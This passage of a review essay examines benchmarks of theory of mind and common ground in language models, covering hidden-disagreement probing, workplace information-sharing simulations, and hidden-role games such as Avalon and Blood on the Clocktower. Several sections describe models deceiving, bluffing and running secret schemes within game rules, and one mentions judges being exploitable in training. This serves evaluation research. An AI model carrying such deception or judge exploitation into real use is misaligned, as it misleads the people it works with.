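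GPT-5.4 then writes the whole dialogue, with a private thought before each line. The characters may state what they mean explicitly in these thoughts, but never aloud. The same model grades the dialogue. If it falls short of full marks, the model gets one more attempt, and the researchers discard the dialogue if that also falls short.

Two PhD students who checked 60 of the test dialogues were a little less impressed, giving an average of 2.45 out of 3 for how well the dialogue hid the disagreements. A 2 means that a careful listener might stop and ask for clarification. If the students gave no 1s, more than half of their ratings were 2s.

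In one test dialogue, Nina, a product manager, and Leo, a data scientist, work on software that detects insider trading. Analysts have complained that its alerts are repetitive, so Nina and Leo agree to reduce "redundant output", check the result on the last two weeks, "refresh the graph" and deal with the "dense clusters". They mean different things by all four. Nina takes redundant output to mean several tickets that tell the same story, while Leo takes it to mean repeated links in the graph that the software builds. Nina also thinks refreshing this graph means running the existing program again, but Leo plans to change how the program builds it.

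### Simulated answers and a validity filter

Nina and Leo are fictional, so Gemini 3 Flash answers for them. When it plays Nina, it gets her agenda, assumptions and thoughts, but only Leo's public profile and what he says. The researchers ran a sample of the questions five times, and about 97% of the answers matched the most common answer to the same question. This consistency is unsurprising, since Nina's assumptions largely determine what she should choose.

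When the two answers differ, GPT-5.4 acts as a validity filter. It accepts the question only if it meets three conditions:

1. The difference reflects a real gap in understanding, not poor wording.
2. The speakers did not openly debate the point in the meeting.
3. No earlier question in the set revealed the same gap.

GPT-5.4 also tries to match each accepted question to a planted disagreement. Let A be the number of accepted questions with a match, B the number of accepted questions without one, and C the number that failed, either because both people gave the same answer or because the filter rejected them. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall in the same way as DToM-Track's check on planned changes. Here they are

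precision = A / (A + C)

recall = planted disagreements found / all planted disagreements

B appears in neither formula. Liu and colleagues accept that a generated dialogue can contain real disagreements that nobody planted, but they leave these out to keep the score stable.

The dialogue between Nina and Leo shows how this can affect a score. IoA-Prober-8B, a small model the researchers trained for the task, asked five questions. Four matched the four planted disagreements and the fifth was a repeat, so precision was 4/5, recall was 1 and F1 was 0.89. GPT-5.4 asked twelve questions and scored zero. Both characters gave the same answer to six of them. The filter rejected another three, classifying their disagreements as already shown in the transcript. The other three were valid but didn't match a planted disagreement.

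One of those three questions was how the team would know the update had worked. Nina's answer was that analysts would see clearer stories, and Leo's was that the graph's measurements would improve. A real team would want to find out about this difference before starting work. The trained model's fifth question was nearly the same, but the filter did match that one to a planted disagreement.

The three rejections are also doubtful. The filter matched these questions to two planted disagreements that the trained model had also found. It counted the disagreements as hidden when the trained model asked about them and as visible when GPT-5.4 did, although the transcript was the same. If it had accepted GPT-5.4's questions and treated one as a repeat, A would have been 2 and C 7, for an F1 of 0.31. The same thing happened once in the only other dialogue printed in full. Two dialogues are too few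 to show how common the problem is, and the filter also rejected 149 of the trained model's 1,336 test questions because it judged the disagreements visible. Rerunning the filter on the same disagreements with differently worded questions would show how consistent it is.

### Results on the synthetic dialogues

Liu and colleagues asked nine existing models to list the hidden disagreements directly, and then to write questions instead. They also gave three of the models the characters' private agendas, assumptions and thoughts.

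| F1 (%) | Asked directly | Writes questions | Writes questions, sees private context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.2 | 49.5 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8 | 43.0 | 82.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.3 | 28.0 | 76.4 |
| IoA-Prober-8B | – | 51.8 | – |

All nine models scored higher when they wrote questions than when they listed disagreements, by 5.7 to 17.9 points. Part of the gain may be because writing questions is easier. A model that lists disagreements has to describe them itself, but a question can succeed as long as the two people pick different options, because their answers then show what they disagree about.

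Choosing good options is still difficult. In one variant, GPT-5.4 picked the four most ambiguous expressions in the dialogue and then asked about them. Its F1 fell to 9.7%, largely because its options were general meanings of a term, and both characters' readings often fitted the same option. Looking for ambiguous words also misses most of the planted disagreements, since only about a quarter involve a single term with two meanings, as in the Torch example. Nearly as many are about standards, where people share a goal but would judge differently whether they had reached it.

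IoA-Prober-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The researchers first trained it on GPT-5.4's successful questions about 300 dialogues, then used reinforcement learning with the F1 score as the reward. Its lead of 2.3 points over GPT-5.4 could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Matching a much larger model is still a good result, but IoA-Prober-8B, unlike GPT-5.4, had been trained on dialogues from the same generator as the test dialogues, with almost the same scoring.

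### What could an outside observer know?

With private context, even Qwen3-8B did far better than any model that saw only the public material. Liu and colleagues conclude that finding hidden disagreements is fundamentally a theory-of-mind task, since a model has to recover each person's private perspective. They also attribute the low scores to a lack of access to information.

The second conclusion is better supported than the first. If the model is given the lead's assumption that Torch means Lua-Torch and the engineer's assumption that it means PyTorch, it only has to compare them. The high scores show that models can write a suitable question once they have been given the disagreement, but not that a better reader could have inferred the disagreement from the transcript.

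The researchers designed the dialogues to make that inference hard, so the better GPT-5.4 follows its instructions, the less evidence the transcript contains. In the other published example, a head of research and a head of product strategy plan an "internal pilot" of an investment model. She means a simulated portfolio, while he expects the firm to invest real money. Liu and colleagues write that the transcript contains no evidence either way, and IoA-Prober-8B missed the disagreement.

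An observer could still have found the disagreement by asking whether the pilot would use real money. Anyone who has attended a few such meetings might ask that about any pilot, without having formed a view of what these two people believe. GPT-5.4 asked what the pilot should produce, but both characters chose the option "a seeded model portfolio or shadow strategy", which covers both readings. So it asked about the right topic but missed the disagreement because of how it had worded the options.

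A score of about 50% therefore has at least two causes: evidence missing from the transcript and mistakes that a model could have avoided. Some of these mistakes were repeats. About a quarter of IoA-Prober-8B's failed questions repeated a disagreement it had already found, and it needed no private information to avoid this. Without the repeats, its precision would rise from about 50% to 57% and its F1 to about 55%.

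There is no human baseline, so we don't know how much better an observer could do. The PhD students rated the dialogues but didn't try to find the disagreements from the public material alone. A useful test would be to give experienced managers the same transcripts and ask each for five questions. If they scored 55%, current models would already be close to what the evidence allows, whereas a score of 75% would mean the models are missing something that people can see.

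IoA-Suite also has no control dialogues like FANToM's. Every conversation contains hidden disagreements, so a model can do well by treating all agreement as insincere. Adding meetings in which both people do mean PyTorch would show whether a model can distinguish real agreement from hidden disagreement.

### Eighteen real meetings

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on 18 real working meetings, which had 43 participants in total and lasted 35 minutes on average. More than half of the meetings had only two people. Three models wrote questions from each transcript, and the participants answered them without knowing which model had written which set. They then saw the questions they had answered differently and marked each one as a genuine hidden disagreement or as invalid, for instance because the meeting had already settled the point.

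| Hidden disagreements per meeting | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.4 | IoA-Prober-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one participant confirms | 1.67 | 1.89 | 2.89 |
| A majority confirms | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.89 |
| Everyone confirms | 0.72 | 0.61 | 1.22 |

Liu and colleagues emphasize the figure of 2.89 disagreements per meeting, or 52 in total, but only 22 of these had every participant's confirmation. They defend the looser rule by arguing that a disagreement may be recognizable only to the person who understood things differently. This is a fair point, but by the time participants judged the questions, they all knew that their answers differed. A participant who still marked a question as invalid may have remembered the group settling the matter. IoA-Prober-8B found the most disagreements under all three rules, which suggests that it learned more than how to imitate the model that wrote its training dialogues.

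None of these numbers measures how many hidden disagreements a meeting contains. After GPT-5.4 merged duplicates, the three models' confirmed questions covered 87 distinct disagreements, or nearly five per meeting. The models mostly found different disagreements, so more questions would probably have uncovered more.

Some people may also have formed their view only when they saw the question. Suppose two colleagues agree to test something on "recent data", and neither has thought about which weeks to use. Asked to choose an option, one picks the last two calendar weeks and the other picks the last complete set of records. The team has found something it needs to settle, but neither person had a private belief about it during the meeting. An option such as "I hadn't thought about this" would separate such cases from disagreements that already existed. Asking the same people again a few days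 later would also help, since people who already held a belief should give the same answer.

The questions also helped teams of language models solve problems when each model had only part of the information needed. Teams of Qwen3-8B solved 16 of 65 problems with ordinary discussion. They solved 23 when IoA-Prober-8B's questions revealed different answers and the team discussed them, and 22 with GPT-5.4's questions. Questions from the untrained Qwen3-8B led to almost as much extra discussion but only 18 solutions, so the benefit came mainly from what the teams discussed rather than how much.

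### Disagreeing and keeping quiet

The lead and the engineer don't know that they disagree. In other meetings, someone knows about a disagreement but says nothing, perhaps because the boss has already decided. The questions in IoA-Suite can't distinguish these situations because they cover what each person understood, but not what that person thinks the others understood. If the engineer had known that the lead meant Lua-Torch and quietly decided to learn PyTorch anyway, the two might have given the same pair of answers. Asking each of them to predict the other's answer would reveal the difference.

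The *MeetingToM* (2026) benchmark focuses on apparent consensus under social pressure. It uses recordings of real people from the AMI Meeting Corpus, so a model can draw on more than the speakers' words. In early August 2026, its download page still listed the annotations as "Coming Soon", so outsiders could not yet check its private-dissent labels.

Those labels matter a great deal, because annotators working from an existing recording cannot ask participants what they really thought. They have to judge from cues such as a pause, a glance or a flat "okay", much as the annotators of the telephone calls had to infer beliefs from what they overheard. Even simpler judgements about AMI meetings are difficult. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (2026) reports that when trained annotators judged whom a speaker was talking to, their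 Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was only about 0.45 to 0.56, although they had the entire conversation. Agreeing on whether someone who said "fine" was privately against the plan is probably harder still.

Silent members make agreement hard to measure, even when researchers have people's individual answers. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reanalyses recorded groups that discussed a logic puzzle about cards. About a fifth of the participants never posted anything. The share of groups that ended in full agreement is 24% if silent members' earlier answers still count, and 57% if only active members count. The figures differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether a silent person came round to the group's answer, kept their own or stopped paying attention, any of which may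 have happened.

The cleanest evidence of private disagreement comes from asking participants for their views during the discussion. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), the participants are language models, and each gives two answers in every round, a public one for the group and a private one that nobody else sees. These answers record any dissent directly, so no annotator has to infer it. The same method could work for people, who could write down their own views before a show of hands.

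In *GroupToM-Bench*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead write the dissent into the scenario. Specialists in psychology and cognitive science designed 240 group situations, decided what each character privately wants and wrote the correct answers. Language models then produced the dialogue, and each scenario has a generated picture of the group. Some scenarios involve the Abilene paradox, in which everybody privately dislikes a plan but supports it because they assume the others favor it.

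On questions about hidden tension and false consensus, people scored 89.4% and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 53.1%. The gap was much smaller on questions about individual beliefs, where people scored 91.7% and GPT-4o scored 79.8%. Both kinds of question have four options, any number of which can be correct, and a model gets credit only for choosing exactly the right ones.

MeetingToM reports a human score, which IoA-Suite lacks. People who hadn't helped build the benchmark gave the designers' answers nearly nine times out of ten, so the material must contain enough evidence to reach them, and missing information can't explain most of the models' errors. But people's expectations may have helped them, because the designers deliberately included points where straightforward reasoning about the group fails, which favors readers who expect it to fail. Tang and colleagues sorted a sample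 of wrong predictions about what a group would do, and almost half of GPT-4o's were that the group would reach a sensible agreement. Real groups often do, so adding scenarios with genuine agreement would show whether people are better than the models at detecting false consensus or just quicker to suspect it.

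## Models as participants: SOTOPIA-TOM and Avalon-ToM-Bench

People who read GroupToM-Bench's scenarios only had to understand what was going on in the group, but a member of the group also has to decide how to act. In *Position*, Riemer and colleagues treat these as separate abilities. *Literal theory of mind* is the ability to predict others' behavior and the beliefs behind it. *Functional theory of mind* is the ability to adapt one's own behavior to others. Most benchmarks test only literal theory of mind, on the assumption that functional theory of mind will follow.

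That assumption is usually safe with people. Ana knows that Chloe still expects to meet at two, so she plans to tell Chloe about the change. A language model might answer every question about Chloe correctly but never mention the new time when it plays Ana.

### Playing against someone who always picks rock

Riemer and colleagues tested this with rock, paper, scissors, a game for two players. The model played 100 rounds against a program that made the same move every time. The researchers measured how often the model predicted that move, and how much worse it played than it could have:

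regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here r*ₜ is what the best possible player would earn in round t, and rₜ is what the model earned. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent who always plays rock, paper earns 1 every round and random play earns 0 on average, so random play has an average regret of 1 per round.

| Player | Correct predictions (%) | Regret per round if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
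|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4 | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8 | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1 | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7 | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7 | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama 2 predicted its opponent's move almost every time and still played little better than chance.

But predicting that a long run of "rock" will continue takes no theory of mind. It is the kind of task language models train on, and the base version of Llama 2 did it better than the chat version. When Mixtral had to reason step by step before predicting, its accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance. The high scores for literal theory of mind may therefore reflect little more than continuing a pattern.

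A model can also play poorly for reasons other than poor tracking of its opponent. In another test, the researchers told Llama 3 70B which move its opponent was about to make, and it still often failed to pick the winning move. Its regret was 0.238 per round, slightly worse than the 0.213 it got from reasoning step by step without being told. Riemer and colleagues suspect that it had trouble reasoning over a long history of rounds. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, point to another possible cause. A model may misjudge whether a situation calls for theory of mind, or how deep to go, which is a separate step from making the right inference.

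The DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason before answering, showed the opposite pattern. It played almost perfectly but correctly predicted its opponent's move only 63.7% of the time. Its regret rose to 0.906 when the opponent's moves depended on the model's own moves.

GPT-5.4, a newer model, had trouble at a different step. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had it play two-player hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs they could read directly. When they gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's current belief, the share of its choices that matched the best option rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. The test was small, with 54 decisions from six matches, but it suggests that GPT-5.4 could use a belief once it had one and struggled to infer it from the game. Llama 3 couldn't reliably use a prediction even when it was certain, and bad moves alone wouldn't have shown which problem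 each model had.

### Speaking as somebody who wasn't listening

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tests something closer to Chloe's situation than these games do, since the opponents in the games don't miss parts of a conversation. A model reads a whole scene and then speaks as a character who couldn't hear or understand part of it. In the office case, the model would read that the meeting had moved to three and then have to speak as Chloe, who still expects to meet at two.

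A character might mention the hidden fact by luck, so each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in that fact, such as four o'clock instead of three. The baseline for lucky guesses is how often characters mention the twin's fact. Across 11 open models, characters used facts from speech they couldn't hear 72 percentage points more often than this baseline, and facts from speech they couldn't understand 67 points more often. Yet most of the models correctly stated what the character had perceived.

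This is stronger evidence than rock, paper, scissors for the gap between literal and functional theory of mind, because the model has to keep its own knowledge separate from the character's. Five of the six proprietary models rarely made the mistake, though changing both the scene's layout and the character's description raised the rate in two of them from near zero to 13 and 21 points. Giving a model only what its character had observed stopped the leaks because, as with PercepToM, the model then had no knowledge to suppress that the character lacked.

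### Three agents plan a layoff

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 160 workplace scenarios from eight sectors, such as healthcare and defense. In each scenario, the same language model plays all three to five characters, who alternate for up to 60 turns. From the start, when the model plays a character, it sees only that character's view. Characters can write to everyone or send a private message, which a program delivers only to the chosen recipients.

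Each character has a role, an objective and some facts marked as public or private. A sharing policy lists what the character may pass on and what it must keep secret. Every character also gets a list of the subjects each role is likely to know about. GPT-5.2 wrote and corrected the scenarios, and four people then reviewed 40 each and found four errors in total.

In one scenario, a manager, an HR officer and a finance officer have to coordinate a layoff. The manager wants to know the earliest date that complies with the rules. HR knows the layoff policy, but also knows that an employee is on protected leave and mustn't reveal this. Finance knows how much money the layoff would save. In the paper's example run, the manager asks Finance about the policy, and HR reveals the employee's leave in a message to everyone.

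GPT-5.2 also judges the finished conversation on four measures. To see how they work, suppose HR may announce the notice period and may send the severance terms privately, but must keep the employee's leave secret. The manager needs to know the notice period and the savings.

- **Disclosure** is the share of listed facts that a character handles correctly. HR shares the first two as it should but reveals the leave, so it scores 2/3.
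- **Inquiry** is the share of needed facts that a character requests from the right person through the right channel. The manager asks Finance about both, so it scores 1/2.
- **Privacy violations** are the number of leaks divided by the number of private facts in the whole group, up to a maximum of 1. One leak among five private facts gives 0.2.
- **Efficiency** depends on how early a character receives the facts it needs, using the median. It is 1 if they arrive in the first round and 0 if they never arrive.

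Disclosure, inquiry and efficiency are averaged over the characters, and the overall score for a scenario is

(disclosure × inquiry × (1 − violations) × efficiency)^(1/4)

With the average scores above and an efficiency of 0.95, the group would score about 0.71 overall. A zero on inquiry would make the overall score zero, however well the group had kept information private.

The table shows the results with an ordinary prompt, and the overall score when the model also keeps notes on what the other characters know, want and think of it.

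| Model (%) | Disclosure | Inquiry | Privacy violations | Overall | Overall, with notes on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.1 | 21.6 | 8.1 | 52.6 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 63.5 | 18.3 | 10.6 | 39.7 | 51.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.3 | 21.1 | 24.3 | 37.9 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.3 | 15.9 | 1.5 | 23.9 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.2 | 13.4 | 3.5 | 19.6 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4o | 43.8 | 15.3 | 9.2 | 15.3 | 40.2 |

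GPT-5 with a "coach" had the best overall score, 62.1%. The coach is a separate call to the same model that analyses the other characters before each turn.

### Does a good colleague have to ask?

Every model did worst on inquiry, and in about 80% of the failures the character never asked. YS and colleagues conclude that models struggle to turn a broad objective into a specific question.

That may be true, but the measure counts only deliberate requests. If HR announces the notice period in the first round, the manager has no reason to ask and gets no credit for that fact. GPT-5's efficiency was 0.98 with the ordinary prompt, so its characters usually received at least half of what they needed almost immediately. Its inquiry score is probably low partly because colleagues volunteered information before its characters asked. A fairer measure would count only the facts a character still lacked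 after the opening rounds.

The privacy score has a similar problem. It divides leaks by the number of private facts, not by the number of messages, so a model can score well because its messages don't get through. DeepSeek-R1 leaked least, but its efficiency was only 0.30, so little information was reaching anyone. It also sometimes broke the required output format or addressed messages to the wrong names.

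A model can also do quite well here without tracking beliefs. HR's instructions forbid revealing the employee's leave, so HR can keep it secret without knowing what the manager believes. Likewise, the manager can see from the list of who knows what that HR is the one to ask about the policy. Belief tracking matters more when characters have to remember who received an earlier private message.

Keeping notes about the other characters raised GPT-4o's overall score from 15.3% to 40.2%. When YS and colleagues had it keep equally long notes about its own plans instead, it scored 32.9%. So most of the gain came from keeping notes at all, and about seven points came from writing about the other characters. Compared with notes about its own plans, notes about the other characters cut privacy violations from 7.1% to 2.7% but also lowered the inquiry score from 33.2% to 27.4%. The researchers made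 this comparison only with GPT-4o, the weakest of the six models overall.

GPT-5.2 seems to be a decent judge of these conversations. Two of the researchers checked its decisions on 30 transcripts and found 94.7% of them correct. Still, a team that includes two of the same researchers describes language model judges as expensive, noisy and easy to exploit in training (He, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*). The team prefers games because the rules determine who won.

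### Avalon: knowing the rules and reading the players

In the game Avalon, each player secretly belongs to the good or the evil side. The evil players know one another, and a good player called Merlin knows who they are. The other good players have to work out who is evil from what people say, how they vote and which missions fail. Even after the good side completes its missions, the evil side can win if its Assassin identifies Merlin, so Merlin has to help the good side without revealing how much he knows.

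A model can play Avalon badly because it misreads the other players or because it doesn't know the rules. Avalon-ToM-Bench, released in August 2026, tests 28 models and splits the game into four tasks to separate knowledge of the rules from inference about other players.

*AVCORP* (2026), which trains models to detect deception, shows why the separation matters. It had models name the evil players in 20 six-player games, each with two evil players. One prompt explained the roles, team sizes, votes and assassination but didn't say how many names to give. Only 2 to 12 of the 20 final answers named exactly two players. The strictest measure counts a list of three names as wrong even if it includes both evil players.

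With this prompt, models trained by reinforcement learning identified exactly the right pair in an average of 3.4 games out of 20. Picking two of the six players at random would be right in about 1.3. Some of the failures probably occurred only because the models were unsure how many players to list. A second prompt stated the number, but it also gave advice on weighing evidence and a fuller history of the game, so comparing the two prompts doesn't isolate the effect of stating the number. A cleaner test would be to ask the model how many evil players there are, tell it the answer and then ask who they are.

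Winning is a less direct measure of inference. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on three social games and raised its win rate in those games against a much stronger model from 33% to 81%. On three games it hadn't trained on, its win rate rose only from 39% to 54%. Much of what it learned was evidently specific to the training games.

Models can also get better at inference without getting better results. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), training on the outcomes of whole Avalon games was unstable. Training models to infer each player's side from a transcript worked better and improved models from three families.

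A model may correctly infer who is evil without thinking much about other minds. Mittal (2026) argues in *Triadic Werewolf* that in a game with two sides, every clue points to the same hidden side. A model that recognizes suspicious language can do well without considering what its opponents want. Mittal's version of Werewolf adds a Jester as a third side. In many versions of such games, the Jester wins by getting voted out, so a player who looks guilty may be doing it on purpose.

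Current models can play these games with some skill. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had models play many matches of Blood on the Clocktower, another hidden-role game. The models carried out elaborate secret schemes and exposed each other's, but they were weaker at long-range strategy. A successful bluff suggests that the bluffing model had some idea of what the others would believe, but it doesn't show how accurately the model was tracking each player's beliefs.

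### Models build the Lego structure

In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven and colleagues had models play the directors and the builder in the Lego puzzle that Zhu and colleagues had recorded people working on.

The paper asks what makes an instruction useful when people know different things. Let d be the facts in a director's picture, w the facts already true of the board, and u the facts that the instruction conveys. An instruction is fully "actionable" if everything in u is true of the picture, at least some of it isn't yet true of the board, and

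|u ∩ d| / |u ∪ (d \ w)| = 1

The paper argues that only an instruction that follows the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation can meet these conditions. Under these maxims, speakers should be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as necessary. False or irrelevant instructions should lead to failed moves, while vague or incomplete ones should lead to moves that are legal but wrong.

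The formula can give a low score to an instruction that tells the builder everything it needs for that turn. Suppose a director's picture shows nine blocks, the board is empty and the director says, "Put a green block in the bottom left corner." The instruction conveys one of the nine missing facts, so its value is 1/9. But the builder can place only one block per turn and needs no other information to do so. Grice also asked speakers not to say more than the conversation currently requires, and listing all nine blocks might well be saying too much.

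Two test conditions removed the information asymmetry. A lone builder who saw all three pictures finished with 92% to 93% of the blocks correctly placed. When directors and a builder all saw the three pictures but had to work by talking, they ended at 40% to 46% after 20 turns, only 10 to 16 points above where they had started. Private information can't explain that poor result. But the lone builder also received three legal moves each turn based on the real target, so the need to communicate doesn't account for the whole gap.

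VanderHoeven and colleagues also score each turn from 0 to 6. A failed move gets 0, a request for clarification gets 1, and a legal move gets at least 2. A legal move earns one more point each for matching the target, matching the director's picture, leaving no errors on the board, and agreement between the utterances. A language model judges only the agreement point. A turn can therefore get 5 out of 6 if the builder guesses correctly while the directors misunderstand each other. Even the agreement point shows only that the directors' words agree, as the lead's and engineer's did when they talked about Torch.

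### Do stated thoughts show what an agent believes?

A judge could probably assess the agents' common ground better by reading their private thoughts as well as their messages. ToMATO and DToM-Track already use characters' voiced thoughts as labels. But unlike those characters, an agent in a game also acts, and its actions may not fit its thoughts. Llama 2, for example, could predict that its opponent would play rock and then play scissors, which loses to rock. Riemer and colleagues also warn that a model can give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

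Xie and colleagues could check such reports because their opponents were programs with known beliefs. GPT-5.4 had to estimate the probability its opponent assigned to GPT-5.4 choosing one of the two options. Its mean squared error was 0.027, about twice the 0.013 it would have got by always answering 50%. Though the reports were a poor record of the opponent's beliefs, they may still have matched what GPT-5.4 took those beliefs to be, and checking that requires a different test.

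To test whether stated beliefs affect what a model does next, Xie and colleagues gave another model they had trained on the game either the opponent's true beliefs or shuffled ones before it made its prediction. The true beliefs didn't clearly improve its predictions, although some individual actions changed. So a belief stated just before an answer can have little useful effect on it.

Asking an agent for its beliefs can also change how it plays. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) describes MafiaScope, a tool that avoids this by questioning a copy of each player after every public remark in the game Mafia and keeping the answers out of the game. The tool compares the answers with the players' true roles and with the original player's votes. If the copy says that Ben is in the mafia and the original votes against Ben, the stated belief is more credible, though a player who suspects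 Ben may vote against someone else for tactical reasons.

In SOTOPIA-TOM, by contrast, the model reads the notes before it acts. The notes clearly affected GPT-4o's behavior, so we can't use them to tell what it would have believed without them.

Researchers can also leave an agent's stated thoughts out of its score. In *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), two agents play ten rounds in which they have to influence each other's beliefs through words and movements, sometimes as partners and sometimes as rivals. The score measures how an agent uses its theory of mind, but as with rock, paper, scissors, a low score could mean that the agent inferred the other's beliefs badly or that it inferred them well and acted on them badly.

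SOTOPIA-TOM could combine the two kinds of evidence. Researchers could pause the layoff conversation and change one line in the manager's notes from "Finance knows the date" to "Finance doesn't know the date". If the manager then tells Finance the date only when the line is changed, the note affects the manager's actions as a belief would.

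## How labels and scoring rules change the conclusion

A benchmark result depends on the answer key and the scoring rule as well as on the model. The main benchmarks differ in their answer keys, their scoring rules, and how much of the conversation the model receives.

| Benchmark | Speakers | Dialogue | Model's viewpoint | Source of gold label | Unit of scoring | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
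| FANToM | Up to 5 at once | Generated | Omniscient observer | Access rule | Question set | 87.5% (32 sets) |
| DIAMONDs | 4–7 | Generated | Omniscient observer | Access rule plus arithmetic | One number | – |
| ToMATO | 2 | Generated | Reads spoken lines only | Hidden thoughts, checked by people | One question | 87.3% |
| DToM-Track | 2 | Generated | Reads spoken lines only | Hidden thoughts and planned changes | One question | – |
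| Common-ToM | 2 | Natural phone calls | Reads an excerpt | Rules applied to human labels | One question | 80.0% (60 questions) |
| Weights Task | 3 | Recorded at a task | Observer with human annotations | Rules applied to human labels | Dice coefficient | – |
| Lego puzzle | 4 | Recorded at a task | Observer with human annotations | Axioms applied to human labels, or the structure | Dice coefficient | – |
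| IoA-Suite | 2 | Generated | Reads spoken lines only | Planted disagreements | F1 | – |
| SOTOPIA-TOM | 3–5 | Generated during the test | Participant | Sharing policy and a model judge | Whole conversation | – |

Unlike Chloe, none of the recorded people in this table missed part of a conversation. The evidence about absent participants comes mainly from FANToM and DIAMONDs, where language models wrote the dialogue and the labels came from the access rule. Models fail the two tasks with recorded groups, but neither task has a human score, so we don't know how well a person would do.

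### Have all three agreed to meet at three?

Suppose a benchmark asks, at three moments in the office case, whether "the meeting is at three" is common ground for Ana, Ben and Chloe. Its labels could use any of these definitions:

1. Everyone accepts it, which is how the Weights Task defines a fact.
2. At least two people accept it, which is the rule in the Lego puzzle.
3. Each person has their own estimate of what all three take as agreed, as in the annotated phone calls.

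| Moment | All accept | At least two accept | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate | Chloe's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Ana and Ben agree | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| After the corridor | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| After the printouts remark | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

After Ben and Chloe talk in the corridor, Ana still thinks Chloe expects to meet at two, and Ben knows that Ana missed the conversation. To label Chloe "yes", an annotator would have to read ahead and guess from her next remark, in which she talks to Ana as if the time were settled. Ana probably changes her mind once she hears that remark, but Ben doesn't hear it. On Stalnaker's strict definition, the answer is "no" at all three moments.

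Two models that ignore the conversation, one always answering "yes" and the other always "no", rank differently depending on what the benchmark tests. If common ground is what everyone accepts, the "yes" model outscores the "no" model two to one. If two acceptances are enough, it leads three to zero. If the questions are about each person's estimate, the "no" model leads six to three.

In the Lego puzzle, the definition also affects how the conversation is divided. Zhu and colleagues start a new turn whenever the computed common ground changes, and give the models the conversation split into these turns. Requiring all four people to accept a placement would therefore change the number of turns, and so the average score per turn.

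Definitions can also shift between an annotation project and the benchmark built on it. Markowska and colleagues' annotation guidelines specify that when two speakers are unequally sure of something, it enters their common ground at the weaker level. If A is certain and B thinks it possible, they share only "possible". Under the rules that Soubki and colleagues later wrote for Common-ToM, A believes that B is certain, which is a worse answer than the one in the guidelines.

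### Two models and four scores

Even with the labels fixed, the scoring rule can determine which model scores higher. Suppose Chloe is back from her call, the three have discussed the slides, and two hypothetical models have to say who knows each of four facts.

| Fact | Correct answer | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting is at three | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben, Chloe | Ana, Ben |
| The room is taken at two | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben, Chloe | Ana, Ben |
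| The slides need a chart | Ana, Ben, Chloe | Ana, Ben, Chloe | Nobody |
| Ben will make the chart | Ana, Ben, Chloe | Ana, Ben, Chloe | Ana, Ben, Chloe |

Model X answered as if everyone knew everything. Model Y's answers reflected that Chloe was out of the room, but got the first fact about the slides wrong.

| Scoring rule | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Per question, one for each person and fact | 10 of 12 (83%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
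| All-correct, one for each fact | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Dice, who knows what | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Dice, who doesn't know what | 0 | 0.57 |

For the third row, each item is a pair such as "Ben knows that the room is taken". The answer key has 10 of these pairs. Model X lists 12, including all 10, so it scores 20/22. Model Y lists 7, all correct, and scores 14/17.

The last row uses the same answers but compares the pairs where somebody does *not* know a fact. The answer key has two such pairs, both about Chloe. Model X lists none and scores 0, while Model Y lists five, including the correct two, and scores 4/7. The Dice coefficient ignores pairs that both lists leave out, so scoring who knows a fact and scoring who doesn't can favor different models.

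Only two of the twelve judgements depend on noticing that Chloe was away. Model Y got both right and Model X got both wrong, so Model Y clearly tracks beliefs better here, even though Model X did better on two of the four measures.

Similarly, in the Weights Task, the tracker built by Khebour and colleagues scored 0.425 on facts and 0.250 on evidence for Group 1, but a perfect 1.000 when the two were combined. When the tracker used only words, its score for facts fell to zero, but the combined score stayed at 1.000. In both cases, it identified the right propositions but not which of them the group had accepted.

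An average also depends on the mix of questions. Ghosh and colleagues report that accuracy in DIAMONDs fell from 80.0% on questions about the whole conversation to 55.1% on questions about a participant's perspective. These appear to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores. On the perspective questions, Claude got 78.4% right when the participant had full information and 28.1% when the participant's information was outdated, so the 55.1% average mainly reflects a roughly even split between these two types of question. Claude would have averaged 73% if nine in ten perspective questions had been about fully informed participants, and 33% if only one in ten had.

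### Six right answers in a row

All-correct scoring lowers a model's score more when its mistakes are scattered across question sets than when they are clustered in a few. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all n questions in a set right with probability pⁿ. For a set of six questions, 90% accuracy per question gives a 53% chance of getting the whole set right, and 97% accuracy gives 83%.

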